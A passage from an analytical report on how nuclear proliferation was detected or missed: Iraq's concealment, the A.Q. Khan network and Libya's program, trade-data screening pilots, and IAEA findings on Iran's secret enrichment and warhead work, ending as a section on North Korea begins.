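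The cheater's dilemma that Braut-Hegghammer describes also discouraged openness. Each admission proved that Iraq had lied before, so inspectors and American officials pressed harder. Jafar Dhia Jafar, who had run Iraq's enrichment work, said that "one cover-up led to another" (quoted in *Harrer on Iraqi WMD*, 2020). The political scientist Reid Pauly argues in his chapter *Sanctions with Inspectors* that the main obstacle was that Washington could not convince Iraq that sanctions would ever end, so Iraq had little reason to be open.

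Braut-Hegghammer found that even when the Iraqi leadership wanted to cooperate, it had trouble getting its own officials to do so. Attempts to cooperate could also look like guilt to outsiders. In his speech to the Security Council, Powell played intercepted messages in which Iraqis ordered others to clean up a site before inspectors came. Helfont writes that Iraqi records show they were worried that traces of a program that had ended long before might cause a false positive.

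### Had sanctions and inspections worked?

Opponents of the war argue that sanctions and inspections had already disarmed Iraq, and the evidence mostly supports this. Inspections led Saddam to destroy his biological weapons. The weak economy under sanctions drove nuclear scientists abroad. Former senior officials told the Iraq Survey Group that by 2002 Iraq could not have restarted its nuclear program even if Saddam had ordered it.

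Bombing had also helped disarm Iraq, though, by hitting nearly all of its key nuclear sites in 1991. Iraq was also evading the sanctions. The October estimate put its illicit oil income at about $3 billion in 2002, up from $580 million in 1998. Saddam raised the pay of people at the atomic energy commission in the late 1990s, and the Iraq Survey Group concluded that he hoped to resume some of his weapons work once sanctions ended. To that end, he tried to placate UN members and subverted the UN's oil-for-food program, as The Christian Science Monitor's *A final take on Iraqi WMD* reports. Sanctions and inspections kept Iraq disarmed for twelve years, but it is hard to say how much longer they would have lasted.

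### Did the miss of 1991 cause the error?

The agencies' own explanation is that missing Iraq's program before the Gulf War made them determined not to be fooled again. Good evidence supports this. In 2002 analysts worried about another surprise like the one in 1991, and several analysts treated the lack of evidence as proof of good concealment.

But the same agencies had been fairly careful for a decade after 1991. As late as December 2000, they reported that Iraq did not seem to have taken major steps towards rebuilding its nuclear program. Their view changed when the tubes and Curveball's reports arrived, while no inspectors were in Iraq to check either. The memory of 1991 probably made analysts too quick to believe the new evidence, but it does not explain why the Army's rocket experts didn't know the size of an Iraqi rocket. The State Department's analysts remembered 1991 too, but still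 judged that the tubes were probably for rockets.

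## How was the A.Q. Khan network found out, and what did Libya's case show?

American and British intelligence agencies correctly worked out that Libya was buying a nuclear program, in the same years that they wrongly concluded Iraq was rebuilding its own. The seller was Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had built Pakistan's uranium enrichment plant. He and his partners sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya for about sixteen years before anyone stopped them. Dutch officials had known since 1975 that he was probably a spy.

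### The theft

In the early 1970s Khan worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to Urenco, the British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. Late in 1974 the Dutch plant at Almelo had him translate designs for its more advanced German machines. He had unsupervised access to them for 16 days, according to a chronology by the Carnegie Endowment (2005). By August 1975 a physicist at Pakistan's embassy in Belgium was asking a Dutch company for inverters, which control centrifuge motors. Khan's employers moved him off enrichment work in October, and he left that December. Back in Pakistan, he used the stolen designs to build the plant that enriched uranium for the country's first nuclear test in 1998. Pakistan had never joined the NPT, so it did not have to tell inspectors about the plant.

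Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economy minister in 1975 and later prime minister, said thirty years afterwards that the CIA had asked the Dutch not to arrest Khan. He summed up the American attitude as "Let him go, we will follow him", according to Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request*. He said the same thing happened in 1986, according to Expatica's *CIA asked us to let nuclear spy go* (2005). The US State Department declined to comment, Rediff reported. The Carnegie chronology also lists two occasions when American officials talked the Dutch out of an arrest, but it dates them to the late 1970s and early 1980s, so the timing is uncertain.

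The Dutch had other warnings. Khan's colleague Frits Veerman told the security service that Khan was spying, which it already knew, according to the Dutch Socialist Party's *How the Netherlands made it possible to create the Islamic nuclear bomb* (2016). The campaign group Stop Wapenhandel says Khan later visited the Netherlands again, at least once with the approval of the service's chief. From 1979 on, the government also hid from parliament how advanced the stolen technology was, according to the broadcaster VPRO's *Atoomspion Khan stal veel geavanceerdere Nederlandse nucleaire technologie dan tot nu toe* (2005).

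Arresting Khan in 1975 might not have stopped Pakistan from getting the bomb, since its atomic energy commission ran a rival weapons program. It would probably have slowed Pakistan down, and it might have stopped the designs from spreading further.

### From buying to selling

Khan could not buy a complete centrifuge plant for Pakistan, so he bought the parts through a network of suppliers and middlemen. He then used the same people to sell. In *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, Albright and Hinderstein say he was motivated by money, pan-Islamism and hostility to Western controls on nuclear technology.

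Khan approached Libya in January 1984, but Libyan officials thought their country lacked the skilled people and industry to use centrifuges. Iran was the first to buy. In 1987 Iranian officials paid about $3 million for designs in a Dubai hotel room, according to openDemocracy. They struggled to build machines from the designs, and in 1993 they ordered centrifuges and parts, which became the basis of Iran's enrichment program. The deliveries included 500 of Pakistan's first model, the P1, which together could have made only about a quarter of a bomb's worth of weapon-grade uranium a year. B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who managed the network's money, later told Malaysian police that the Iranians had paid for two containers of used centrifuges with two briefcases of cash.

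In late 1990, when Iraq was under embargo for invading Kuwait, Khan offered to help it make centrifuges and a bomb. Iraqi officials suspected an American sting, because Pakistan was a US ally, and asked for a sample. They later told inspectors that nothing had come of the offer. North Korea seems to have received centrifuge designs, a few sample machines and lists of suppliers. Albright and Hinderstein think Egypt turned Khan down, and Pakistani investigators reportedly found that his middlemen had made Syria an offer but delivered nothing.

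Libya became the network's biggest customer. It agreed to a first purchase in 1991, but the UN imposed an embargo the next year over the bombing of an American airliner, and much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai. Iranian scientists saw it there and took some. Libya went back to Khan in 1995. By late 2000 it had ordered 5,000 of the faster P2 centrifuges, and it later raised the order to 10,000. A plant of that size could have produced enough uranium for about ten bombs a year. British analysts judged that this was the first time a private business had offered a customer everything needed to make highly enriched uranium for weapons.

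### A million parts

A P2 has about 100 different components, so the Libyan order came to roughly a million parts. The network spread the work among small firms. Scomi Precision Engineering in Malaysia made aluminum parts, about 15% of the total, and its owners seem not to have known what they were for. Workshops in Turkey assembled motors, power supplies and magnets from European components. In South Africa, Tradefin built the system that feeds uranium gas into the centrifuges and draws it off. Johan Meyer of Tradefin later admitted to prosecutors that he knew it was for an enrichment plant. The system was meant for 1,000 centrifuges, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*.

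Most of the goods went through Dubai under false papers, and the network repackaged them there for Libya. Libyan technicians went to Dubai for weeklong training courses, the Los Angeles Times (2004) reported. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008), the agency's fullest account of the program, lists 13 countries where firms or people made or shipped equipment for Libya, including Germany, Japan, Singapore and Liechtenstein.

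### Watching instead of acting

By the early 1990s Western intelligence agencies suspected that Pakistan was helping Iran with centrifuges, but little happened. Albright and Hinderstein say that the United States too often put other priorities ahead of stopping Khan, and that successive Pakistani governments denied everything and blocked investigations. British analysts had only scattered clues until 2000, when they realised that Khan was running an international business. Britain and the United States then watched it for more than three years.

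| Period | What Libya received, by the IAEA's account | What British analysts had concluded |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 20 assembled P1 centrifuges and parts for 200 more | Khan was sometimes discussing sales |
| 2000 | Two P2 centrifuges and the first uranium gas from the network | April: Khan had links to enrichment sales to a customer, probably Libya. September: the network was moving into mass production |
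| 2001 to early 2002 | More uranium gas, a machine workshop and papers on bomb design | Khan was running the network through associates in Dubai and had factories in Malaysia |
| Late 2002 to 2003 | P2 parts in large quantities | The network was central to Libya's weapons program, and Libya's progress was becoming dangerous |

The agencies delayed acting to learn the full extent of the network and understand its other customers' programs. An early seizure would have closed one route and warned everyone else. By waiting, they identified middlemen, banks and shipping companies. Later they could show Libyan officials how much they knew, which made it harder for Libya to hide anything.

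While the agencies waited, Libya was receiving nuclear material and the plans for a bomb. Albright and Hinderstein trace the plans, which include handwritten notes from lectures by Chinese weapon experts, to a Chinese warhead of about 500 kg. Libya eventually gave up the hardware, but anyone who had held the plans could have copied them, and nobody knows who else has copies. IAEA investigators found that the network kept much of its sensitive information in electronic form, including some on weapon design. The cargo the agencies eventually seized showed that they had not learned everything by waiting.

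Judged by Libya alone, waiting was a defensible risk, because the country was still years from a bomb when the agencies acted. The earlier decisions to let Khan go look much worse. The CIA had proposed to follow him, but he sold to Iran and probably North Korea before anyone shut down his network.

### The seizure

The CIA had penetrated the Malaysian company, according to the Wilson Center's *The Black Market in Nuclear Technology*. American officials quoted in a press account republished by OODA Loop said that spy satellites followed a shipment from the company's factory to Dubai in 2003. There, they said, the network relabelled it "used machinery" and put it on a German-owned ship, the BBC China. German and Italian authorities helped divert the ship to the Italian port of Taranto, where it was inspected on 4 October, according to The Washington Times (2007). Three consignments had left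 the factory before this one, according to RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux*. The ship was also carrying many Turkish centrifuge parts, which the Americans and their allies failed to remove. Those parts reached Libya, which later handed them over.

The United States was already pressing Pakistan. The journalist Gordon Corera said in a talk at the Carnegie Council (2006) that CIA director George Tenet had confronted President Pervez Musharraf with the details of Khan's business in a New York hotel a few months before Libya's announcement. In January 2004 Secretary of State Colin Powell phoned Musharraf and warned him that Washington was about to go public. Khan confessed on television on 4 February and claimed sole responsibility, which many experts doubted. Pakistan gave him a conditional pardon and put him under house arrest. It allowed the IAEA to send him written questions but let no outsider interview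 him.

Police and prosecutors in about ten other countries opened cases. Albright and Hinderstein suspect that early publicity about the seizure damaged some of these cases by alerting members of the network, who then destroyed evidence.

### What inspectors found in Libya

On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it was giving up its weapons of mass destruction programs, including an undeclared chemical stock. IAEA inspectors were in the country before the month ended.

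Libya's safeguards agreement had been in force since July 1980, and its declared program consisted of a Soviet-built research reactor and a small test assembly at Tajura. From the early 1980s a foreign expert helped Libyan technicians try to develop a centrifuge, but they did not succeed. Between 1984 and 1990 Libyan scientists also irradiated several dozen small uranium samples in the declared reactor and separated a little plutonium at the laboratory next door. Inspectors missed this forbidden work even though they were responsible for checking the site. They missed Libya's undeclared activities for about twenty years, and *Detect, Dismantle, and Disarm* traces the discovery of these activities to Libya's announcement after secret talks, not to routine safeguards. British intelligence had linked Khan to a probable Libyan buyer about five years after Libya resumed its purchases, which was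 early enough to count as a timely catch.

Libya had made little progress for the money it had spent. It ran its first successful test of a single P1 centrifuge in October 2000 and began to connect machines into cascades, the linked groups that enrich uranium step by step. It had not completed any cascades when it moved the equipment in April 2002 for security reasons. It had received no rotors for the P2s. It had about 2 tonnes of uranium gas and 2,263 tonnes of yellowcake from Niger, but no way to turn the yellowcake into more gas. Inspectors found no sign that anyone had worked on the bomb design. Albright and Hinderstein estimate that Libya could have put the plant together in four or five years if it had kept going and nobody had exposed the network.

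Some of the inspectors' conclusions rest on little evidence. The agency called Libya's account "consistent" with its findings where records and samples matched it, and "not inconsistent" where too little evidence survived to confirm it but nothing contradicted it. It used the second phrase for most of the older history. The timeline Libya supplied in 2003 left out its dealings with Khan before 1995. Inspectors heard of them from members of the network in 2007, and Libya then filled in the gap. Inspectors had also found traces of highly enriched uranium on Libyan equipment, which Libya blamed on its foreign suppliers. Tests on centrifuge parts from Pakistan supported that explanation in 2005.

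In March 2004 the IAEA's board found that Libya had broken its safeguards agreement. The board reported the matter to the Security Council "for information purposes only" and commended Libya for correcting the breach (resolution attached to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab*, 2004).

### Why Libya gave up

The Stimson Center credits sanctions, diplomacy and incentives for Libya's decision to give up its weapons program. Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's ruler, had been trying to mend relations with the West since the late 1990s, largely because he wanted American investment. The embargo had also blocked the 1991 deal with Khan. But Libya placed its largest centrifuge order while seeking better relations. Gaddafi may have thought he could have both the program and the investment, so his wish for investment doesn't explain why he gave up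 the program when he did.

The timing fits the Iraq war better. Libya opened secret talks with the United States and Britain in March 2003, the month of the invasion, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Libya's Nuclear Update* (2004). An opinion column in The Washington Times tied Gaddafi's decision to give up his weapons program to the overthrow of Saddam Hussein. Yet centrifuge parts were still on their way to Libya seven months after the talks began, which is odd if he had already decided to give up the program out of fear.

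The seizure of the cargo better explains how much Gaddafi disclosed than why he sought a deal. The Los Angeles Times reported that the seizure spurred him to renounce his weapons, but he was already negotiating by then. He probably wanted a deal before 2003, and the Iraq war made him move faster. Libya had not yet decided whether to admit everything, however, and the seizure allowed British and American officials to confront it with the parts.

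Gaddafi was overthrown and killed in 2011. The Stimson Center thinks this taught other governments that giving up a nuclear program doesn't guarantee security.

### What export controls can see

Export controls require companies to get a license for listed items, and the applications show officials the item, the stated buyer and the claimed use. Officials learn much less when the item is dual-use, meaning it also has ordinary industrial uses, or when the stated buyer is a trading company that will send it on. A small firm that machines one part from a drawing may never learn what the part is for. Khan's network bought metals, machine tools and subcomponents in Europe, where controls were fairly strict, and had them turned into centrifuge parts elsewhere.

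Some countries' membership in the Nuclear Suppliers Group even helped the network. South Africa and Turkey were members, so companies there could buy from other members with almost no checks on end use. Malaysia was outside the group, and its officials and companies knew little about nuclear technology. Customs officers could not inspect the designs and manufacturing manuals, which Albright and Hinderstein consider the key to the network's success.

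The rotors were harder to get because they needed exceptionally strong steel and very precise work. Tradefin tried to make them and failed. Controlling the few items that are hardest to get may therefore do more good than controlling a long list of ordinary ones.

Governments tightened export rules in 2004. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 required every state to have export controls, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed that members should be able to block unlisted goods that might be meant for a weapons program. Members told each other about sales they had refused but not sales they had approved, and the IAEA didn't routinely hear of either. That made it hard for anyone to see that a series of harmless-looking purchases added up to a centrifuge plant. Albright and Hinderstein wanted a treaty under which states would report sensitive exports to a body with the power to check them.

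### Searching public trade records

Researchers have since tried to add up such purchases from public data. *Signals in the Noise* (Arterburn, Dumbacher and Stoutland, 2021) describes a two-year pilot in which two American nonprofits, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and C4ADS, used commercial copies of shipping records that name each consignment's sender and receiver. Searching by product code helped little in finding new suspects, because the codes are too broad to separate nuclear goods from ordinary ones.

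Tracing companies through their suppliers worked better. For Pakistan, C4ADS started with 55 buyers that the American or Japanese government had already linked to the nuclear program. It identified their foreign suppliers, then looked for other Pakistani companies that bought from them, and found 3,080 new names. The US government later added at least six of the companies C4ADS considered especially risky to its export control list.

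The team also trained two machine learning models. One recognised known buyers from details such as addresses and trading partners, even when records misspelled their names, and flagged up to twice as many of their shipments as a simple name search. In one weekly batch it flagged 46 of 6,179 shipments, of which analysts found two to be false alarms. The other model learned what ordinary trade looked like and flagged records that didn't fit. It reduced 4.3 million records to 50 leads, and the US government later listed four of the companies identified. It also flagged a company near an enrichment site that had bought lathes, valves and heat exchangers and had no recorded trade with any known suspect.

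This is promising, but Arterburn and colleagues go too far when they suggest that proliferators may one day find it impossible to evade detection. Six listings out of 3,080 names are little evidence of how many of the other companies were innocent. They also started from a country whose weapons program was already known, and they had not yet tested the second model on regularly updated data. Governments can restrict the records, and smugglers can falsify them. The centrifuge parts on the BBC China were shipped as used machinery, so the label would not have revealed them. The pilot's method might still have flagged the shipment if the sender in Dubai had also supplied Pakistan's known buyers.

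## How was Iran's secret nuclear work discovered?

Iran signed the NPT in 1968, and IAEA inspectors have visited its declared nuclear sites since the mid-1970s. From 1985 Iran also developed centrifuges in secret, with drawings and parts from Khan's network, and later worked on a warhead. Outsiders found these projects one at a time between 2002 and 2020, and inspectors usually needed someone else to tell them where to look.

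| What Iran hid | Start | Came to light | Who found it | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge program, including the plant at Natanz | 1985 | August 2002 | An exile opposition group | 17 years |
| Uranium tests at the Kalaye Electric workshop | 1999 | September 2003 | IAEA inspectors, from swabs | 4 years |
| Amad, the warhead program | Late 1990s | 2004 | American intelligence, from documents | 5 years or more |
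| Enrichment plant at Fordow | Early 2000s, or 2007 by Iran's account | September 2009 | Western intelligence, which knew earlier | 2 to about 7 years |
| Uranium conversion plant at Varamin | 1997 | 2018 | Israeli intelligence, then IAEA swabs in 2020 | 21 years |
| Equipment store at Turquzabad | 2009 | 2018 | Israeli intelligence, then IAEA swabs in 2019 | 9 years |

### Natanz

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, announced that Iran was building secret nuclear plants at Natanz and Arak. Many analysts suspect that a foreign intelligence service gave the group its information. If so, that service detected the plants before the public learned of them.

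Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, asked Iran about the reports that September, but he couldn't visit Natanz until February 2003. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), the first of three reports with that title that year, describes what Iran then declared. A pilot plant was nearly finished, with more than 100 of about 1,000 planned centrifuge casings in place. Iran was also building a commercial plant next to it for more than 50,000 centrifuges.

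Building Natanz in secret was probably not yet a violation. Under its 1970s arrangements with the IAEA, Iran only had to report a new plant 180 days before nuclear material arrived there. In 1992 the IAEA's board asked states to report a plant as soon as they decided to build it, but Iran accepted this stricter rule only after ElBaradei's visit.

Iran had clearly broken its agreement in another way, by importing about 1,800 kg of natural uranium in 1991 without telling the IAEA. The supplier country had only recently confirmed the sale, after repeated enquiries from the agency. Iran argued that the amount was too small to need reporting, but the agency rejected this.

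Iran first said that it had started work on centrifuges in 1997 and developed them from published research. According to the IAEA's second report, Iran admitted in August 2003 that it had decided to build them in 1985 and had received drawings through a foreign middleman around 1987. The centrifuge program had stayed hidden for 17 years. The exiles exposed the plant at Natanz before it had enriched any uranium, so this still counts as a timely catch.

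### How swabs helped to break a denial

In February 2003, the IAEA asked whether Iran had enriched uranium at the Tehran workshop of a company called Kalaye Electric. Iran replied that it had made centrifuge parts there but had never put uranium into a centrifuge, at Kalaye or anywhere else. Iran was legally required to declare any place where it enriched uranium, but not a workshop that only made parts, because such a workshop is not a nuclear facility.

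The agency asked to take swabs. Iran refused, saying that only the Additional Protocol would oblige it to agree. In March it let inspectors into part of the site but kept one building closed, claiming it was used for storage and nobody had the keys. It opened the whole workshop in May and allowed swabs in August. By then it had altered the premises considerably, saying it was converting them into a laboratory.

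The agency had other reasons to doubt the denial. Inspectors had weighed the uranium gas from the 1991 import and found 1.9 kg missing. Iran blamed leaking valves and the summer heat in the storeroom. Centrifuge experts who visited Natanz recognised an early European design, and judged that nobody could have reached that stage from published papers and computer models alone, without testing the machines on uranium gas. Inspectors had swabbed the pilot plant at Natanz before any uranium went in, and the laboratory found particles of highly enriched uranium.

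Iran said in August that these particles had come in on imported centrifuge parts. That answer contradicted its earlier claim to have developed the machines at home.

On 16 September the agency gave Iran the results from Kalaye. Despite the alterations, the swabs had picked up particles of both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium, and nothing in Iran's declared stock matched them. The board had just given Iran until the end of October to account for everything. On 21 October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium gas at Kalaye, using the missing 1.9 kg. The IAEA's November report dates these tests to between 1999 and 2002 and gives the highest enrichment as 1.2%. Iran had also told inspectors that the centrifuges from Kalaye were scrap, but it had stored them elsewhere in Tehran and showed them to inspectors at the end of the month.

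Swabs are useful against this kind of denial because a state has to declare all its uranium, so even one particle that doesn't fit the declaration needs an explanation. But the Kalaye particles did not prove on their own that Iran had tested centrifuges there, since contaminated imported parts could have left them. Iran admitted the tests when it faced the swab results, the missing gas, the experts' judgment and a deadline all at once. The swabs also picked up particles of highly enriched uranium, which raised the suspicion that Iran had made bomb material, but later tests on centrifuge parts from Pakistan largely supported Iran's claim that the particles had come with the imports.

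Laboratory work exposed other lies. Iran had denied ever making uranium tetrafluoride, a compound used to make the gas that centrifuges enrich. In July 2003 the agency found some in waste samples that did not match the declared stock, and the following month Iran admitted to experiments in making it. By November Iran had also admitted to a laser enrichment program and to separating a little plutonium between 1988 and 1992.

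Iran made the plutonium by irradiating uranium in the Tehran research reactor, which inspectors visited. It later reported this uranium to the agency as lost in processing. Inspectors expect some such losses, so the false report did not stand out.

The November report concluded that Iran had hidden its centrifuge work for 18 years and had kept concealing nuclear activities until October. It found no evidence "to date" linking the work to a weapons program. Iran suspended enrichment and agreed to act as if the Additional Protocol were in force.

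### The warhead program

Iran had run a weapons program, which it called the Amad Plan. According to the Washington Institute, an American think tank, from the late 1990s Amad brought together work on preparing uranium for enrichment, developing high explosives, and redesigning the nose of the Shahab-3 missile, apparently to carry a nuclear warhead.

Amad was discovered through intelligence rather than inspections. American intelligence obtained a large set of Iranian documents about it in 2004, and the IAEA received them the next year. Iran called them forgeries. The agency spent years looking for confirmation, then set out its evidence in an annex to one of its regular reports (IAEA, 2011). By then it had more than 1,000 pages of documents, along with satellite photographs and intelligence from ten member states, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. agency alleges suspicious activities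 in Iran nuclear program* (2011).

American agencies had also kept collecting intelligence, and in December 2007 they published the main findings of a new National Intelligence Estimate, which surprised many people. They judged "with high confidence" that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in the autumn of 2003. They attributed the halt mainly to growing international scrutiny and pressure after Iran's undeclared work was exposed. They also judged that Iran was at least keeping open the option of a weapon, according to the text reprinted in World Politics Review's *NIE on Iran's Nuclear Weapons*. They had only "moderate confidence" that Iran had not restarted the work by mid-2007, as the Los Angeles Times' *Iran's nuclear ambitions on hold, U.S. agencies conclude* reported.

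The agencies defined a weapons program as designing a warhead and enriching uranium in secret. That definition excluded Iran's declared enrichment at Natanz, which had resumed. Iran was therefore still making progress towards bomb material, the hardest part of building a bomb, but the headlines were about the halt. Goodman and Bowen (2008) wrote in *Behind Iran's nuclear weapons "halt"* that the estimate removed any grounds for military action for the foreseeable future.

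### Fordow

In September 2009 the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran was building a secret enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, near the city of Qom. Iran had written to the IAEA about the plant a few days earlier, probably because it had learned that the plant had been discovered.

Iran said it decided in 2007 to build the Fordow plant as a backup in case someone bombed Natanz. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, trace it instead to the Amad weapons program. They say that Iran designed Fordow to turn low-enriched uranium from Natanz into weapon-grade uranium, and that the project continued in secret after Amad ended, until Western intelligence found it several years later. The three have long argued for tough measures against Iran, but the plant's design fits their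 account better than Iran's. Fordow was to hold about 3,000 centrifuges, too few to fuel a power reactor but enough to supply a bomb.

The IAEA was poorly placed to find Fordow on its own. In February 2006 Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and in March 2007 it stopped applying the rule on reporting new plants early, as the UK government noted. The agency held that a state could not drop that rule unilaterally, so it considered Fordow an undeclared facility, which Iran disputed.

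Fordow had no working centrifuges when the three leaders exposed it, so this was another timely catch. But Iran kept the plant, put it under safeguards, finished building it, and by 2025 was using it to enrich uranium to 60%.

### What the 2015 deal let inspectors see

In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. In return for sanctions relief, Iran accepted limits meant to last ten to fifteen years. It could enrich uranium only to 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kg of the enriched gas. It could run about 5,000 old centrifuges at Natanz, but could not use uranium in its centrifuges at Fordow. American officials estimated that these limits would lengthen the time Iran needed to make material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

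The monitoring went well beyond normal safeguards. From January 2016 Iran again applied the Additional Protocol and the rule requiring it to report new plants. It also let the IAEA watch the workshops that made centrifuge rotors and track uranium from the mills that concentrated the ore onward. To supply a second Fordow, Iran would have needed secret sources of centrifuges and uranium as well as a secret site.

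If Iran refused access to a suspicious site, the parties to the deal could settle the dispute within 24 days. Critics said this would give Iran time to clean up. The evidence on whether such cleanups work is mixed. Iran had about five months to clean Kalaye and failed. But in late 2003 and early 2004 it razed Lavisan-Shian, a weapons research site in Tehran, so thoroughly that inspectors could take no useful samples.

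As part of the deal, the IAEA also closed its inquiry into Amad. The IAEA (2015) concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 and continued some of the work afterwards. The agency found no credible sign of this work after 2009 and thought it had not gone beyond feasibility studies and gaining certain technical skills.

### How the monitoring collapsed

President Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran stayed within them for another year, then gradually began to exceed them. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and that April it began enriching uranium to 60%, a level that requires most of the work needed to reach weapon grade.

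In 2022 Iran had the IAEA's extra cameras and monitors removed. *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025) says that the agency had "lost continuity of knowledge" about Iran's centrifuge production, among other things. After a gap of years, inspectors can't work out how many centrifuges Iran made or where it put them.

Inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants and measure the uranium there. By May 2025 Iran had about 400 kg enriched to 60%, which contains roughly 240 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA counts that as nine or ten significant quantities. Inspectors could therefore track the growing stock of near-weapon-grade uranium fairly well, but they had little idea whether Iran had spare centrifuges for a hidden plant that could enrich it to weapon grade.

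### The archive and the sites it led to

In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took tens of thousands of pages and files about Amad. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu presented them on television at the end of April, about a week before Trump left the deal. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2018), a Washington think tank that opposed the deal, studied the documents and reported that Amad was meant to produce five missile warheads and to have its own uranium mine, conversion plant and enrichment plant, and that the work did not stop after the "halt order" of 2003.

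The archive mostly confirms the main point of the 2007 American estimate. Iran did shut down its large, organised program in 2003, and the IAEA still thinks so. But the estimate's word "halted" looks too strong, because some weapons research continued in smaller and better-hidden form. If Albright and colleagues are right about Fordow, the American agencies were also wrong that Iran had ended its secret effort to enrich uranium for a bomb.

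Israel had a strong motive to make the documents look damaging, and forged papers from Niger had already misled governments that trusted them. The IAEA tested the documents from Israel by visiting the places connected with them.

In September 2018 Netanyahu told the United Nations that Iran had a secret nuclear warehouse at Turquzabad, a district of Tehran. Fortune (2025) describes the site as a rug-cleaning plant, where inspectors found man-made uranium particles in 2019. Albright and colleagues report that satellite images showed containers coming and going there from 2010 to 2018. Iran had cleaned the site before inspectors arrived.

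Iran refused for months to open two other sites, Varamin and Marivan, but inspectors got into both in 2020 and found man-made uranium there too (IAEA, 2025). Varamin had been a pilot plant for converting uranium, and Iran had cleaned it out in 2003 and 2004. Iran had tested explosives at Marivan in 2003. It knocked down buildings there after the agency asked for access, and later demolished a control bunker that inspectors had not been able to enter.

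### The report of May 2025 and the board's finding

Iran never explained the particles to the IAEA's satisfaction. In November 2024 the agency's board asked for a full assessment, which the agency delivered on 31 May 2025 as *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025) quotes the assessment's central conclusion, that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan were part of "an undeclared structured nuclear programme" that lasted until the early 2000s.

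The agency now thought that Amad had gone further than it had judged in 2015. According to Albright and colleagues' summary, the agency assessed that in 2003 Iran had built small neutron sources, which start the chain reaction in a bomb, and had set them off inside scaled-down implosion devices. It also assessed that Iran had carried out four tests at Marivan with full-scale hemispheres of explosive, and had planned a "cold test" of a complete device with ordinary uranium in place of bomb material. A cold test is commonly the last test before building a weapon. The agency doesn't know whether Iran carried it out.

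The agency also could not say what had happened to the uranium from these sites. Iran may have used it up, mixed it with declared material, or kept it outside safeguards. The agency had conclusive evidence that Iran had obtained confidential agency documents, including questions inspectors planned to ask.

Iran rejected all this in its *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). It said that Israel had supplied forged evidence, that the board had closed the matter in 2015, and that saboteurs had probably planted the particles. It said Varamin had been a plant for extracting sodium sulphate, but inspectors found no trace of the chemical there. It also said scrap-metal scavengers had pulled down the building at Marivan.

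Many of the leads did come from Iran's worst enemy, as Iran says, but the agency's own inspectors took the swabs. Sabotage would have required someone to plant uranium at three separate places, and the agency says particles from Turquzabad match some from a declared laboratory in Tehran. Sabotage also wouldn't explain why Iran kept clearing sites before inspectors came. The Arms Control Association supported the deal, but its *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* also calls Iran's appeal to the 2015 closure unconvincing, because the agency was trying to account for nuclear material, not reopen the weapons inquiry.

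The association put more weight on the agency's statement, in the same report, that it had "no credible indications" of an ongoing undeclared structured program. The association warned that a vote against Iran could wreck the talks then under way between Washington and Tehran.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board voted that Iran was in breach of its safeguards agreement, its first such finding against Iran since 2005. Diplomats said the board would need to pass a second resolution to send the case to the UN Security Council, according to Iran International's *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution*. After the 2005 finding, the board did not send the case to the Council until February 2006. Israel attacked Iran the day after the 2025 vote.

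### Success or failure?

Forty years after Iran decided to build centrifuges, it had no known nuclear weapon. Outsiders had found both of its large enrichment plants before either worked. If American intelligence was right, the exposure of Natanz also led Iran to shut down Amad, a program few outsiders knew about. Baker notes that the older safeguards missed other programs too, but that outsiders discovered each one, or its government abandoned it, before it produced a bomb.

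The inspectors' own record is much weaker. An exile group, Western intelligence services and Israeli agents who stole Iranian files made most of the big discoveries, and inspectors then confirmed them and forced out the details. That work was valuable because without their swabs Iran could have kept up its denials. But even the strongest monitoring did not lead inspectors to Turquzabad, where Iran stored equipment throughout the years when the JCPOA was working as intended. The IAEA went there only after Netanyahu named it. Turquzabad was a storehouse, not a plant, so missing it was less serious than missing Fordow would have been.

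On balance, Iran is a success for detection, at least for uranium enrichment, the part that mattered most. An enrichment plant is big, takes years to build and needs foreign parts, so there are many ways to find it. Warhead research needs only a few buildings and some skilled people, and in Iran outsiders found it only through documents, after the main program had ended.

Detection did much less to limit what Iran could do. Iran kept Natanz and Fordow after each was exposed, and learned to enrich uranium while under inspection. The claim that outsiders found every major site is also based only on the sites they know about. Amad's planners wanted a larger uranium conversion plant, for example, and the IAEA has no information on whether Iran built it.

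## Why did catching North Korea not stop it?

North Korea let IAEA inspectors into its nuclear centre at Yongbyon in May 1992. By July, chemical analysis of their samples had given them the first evidence contradicting its account of the plutonium it had made. Fourteen years later North Korea tested a nuclear bomb, and it now probably has dozens.

### What the samples showed

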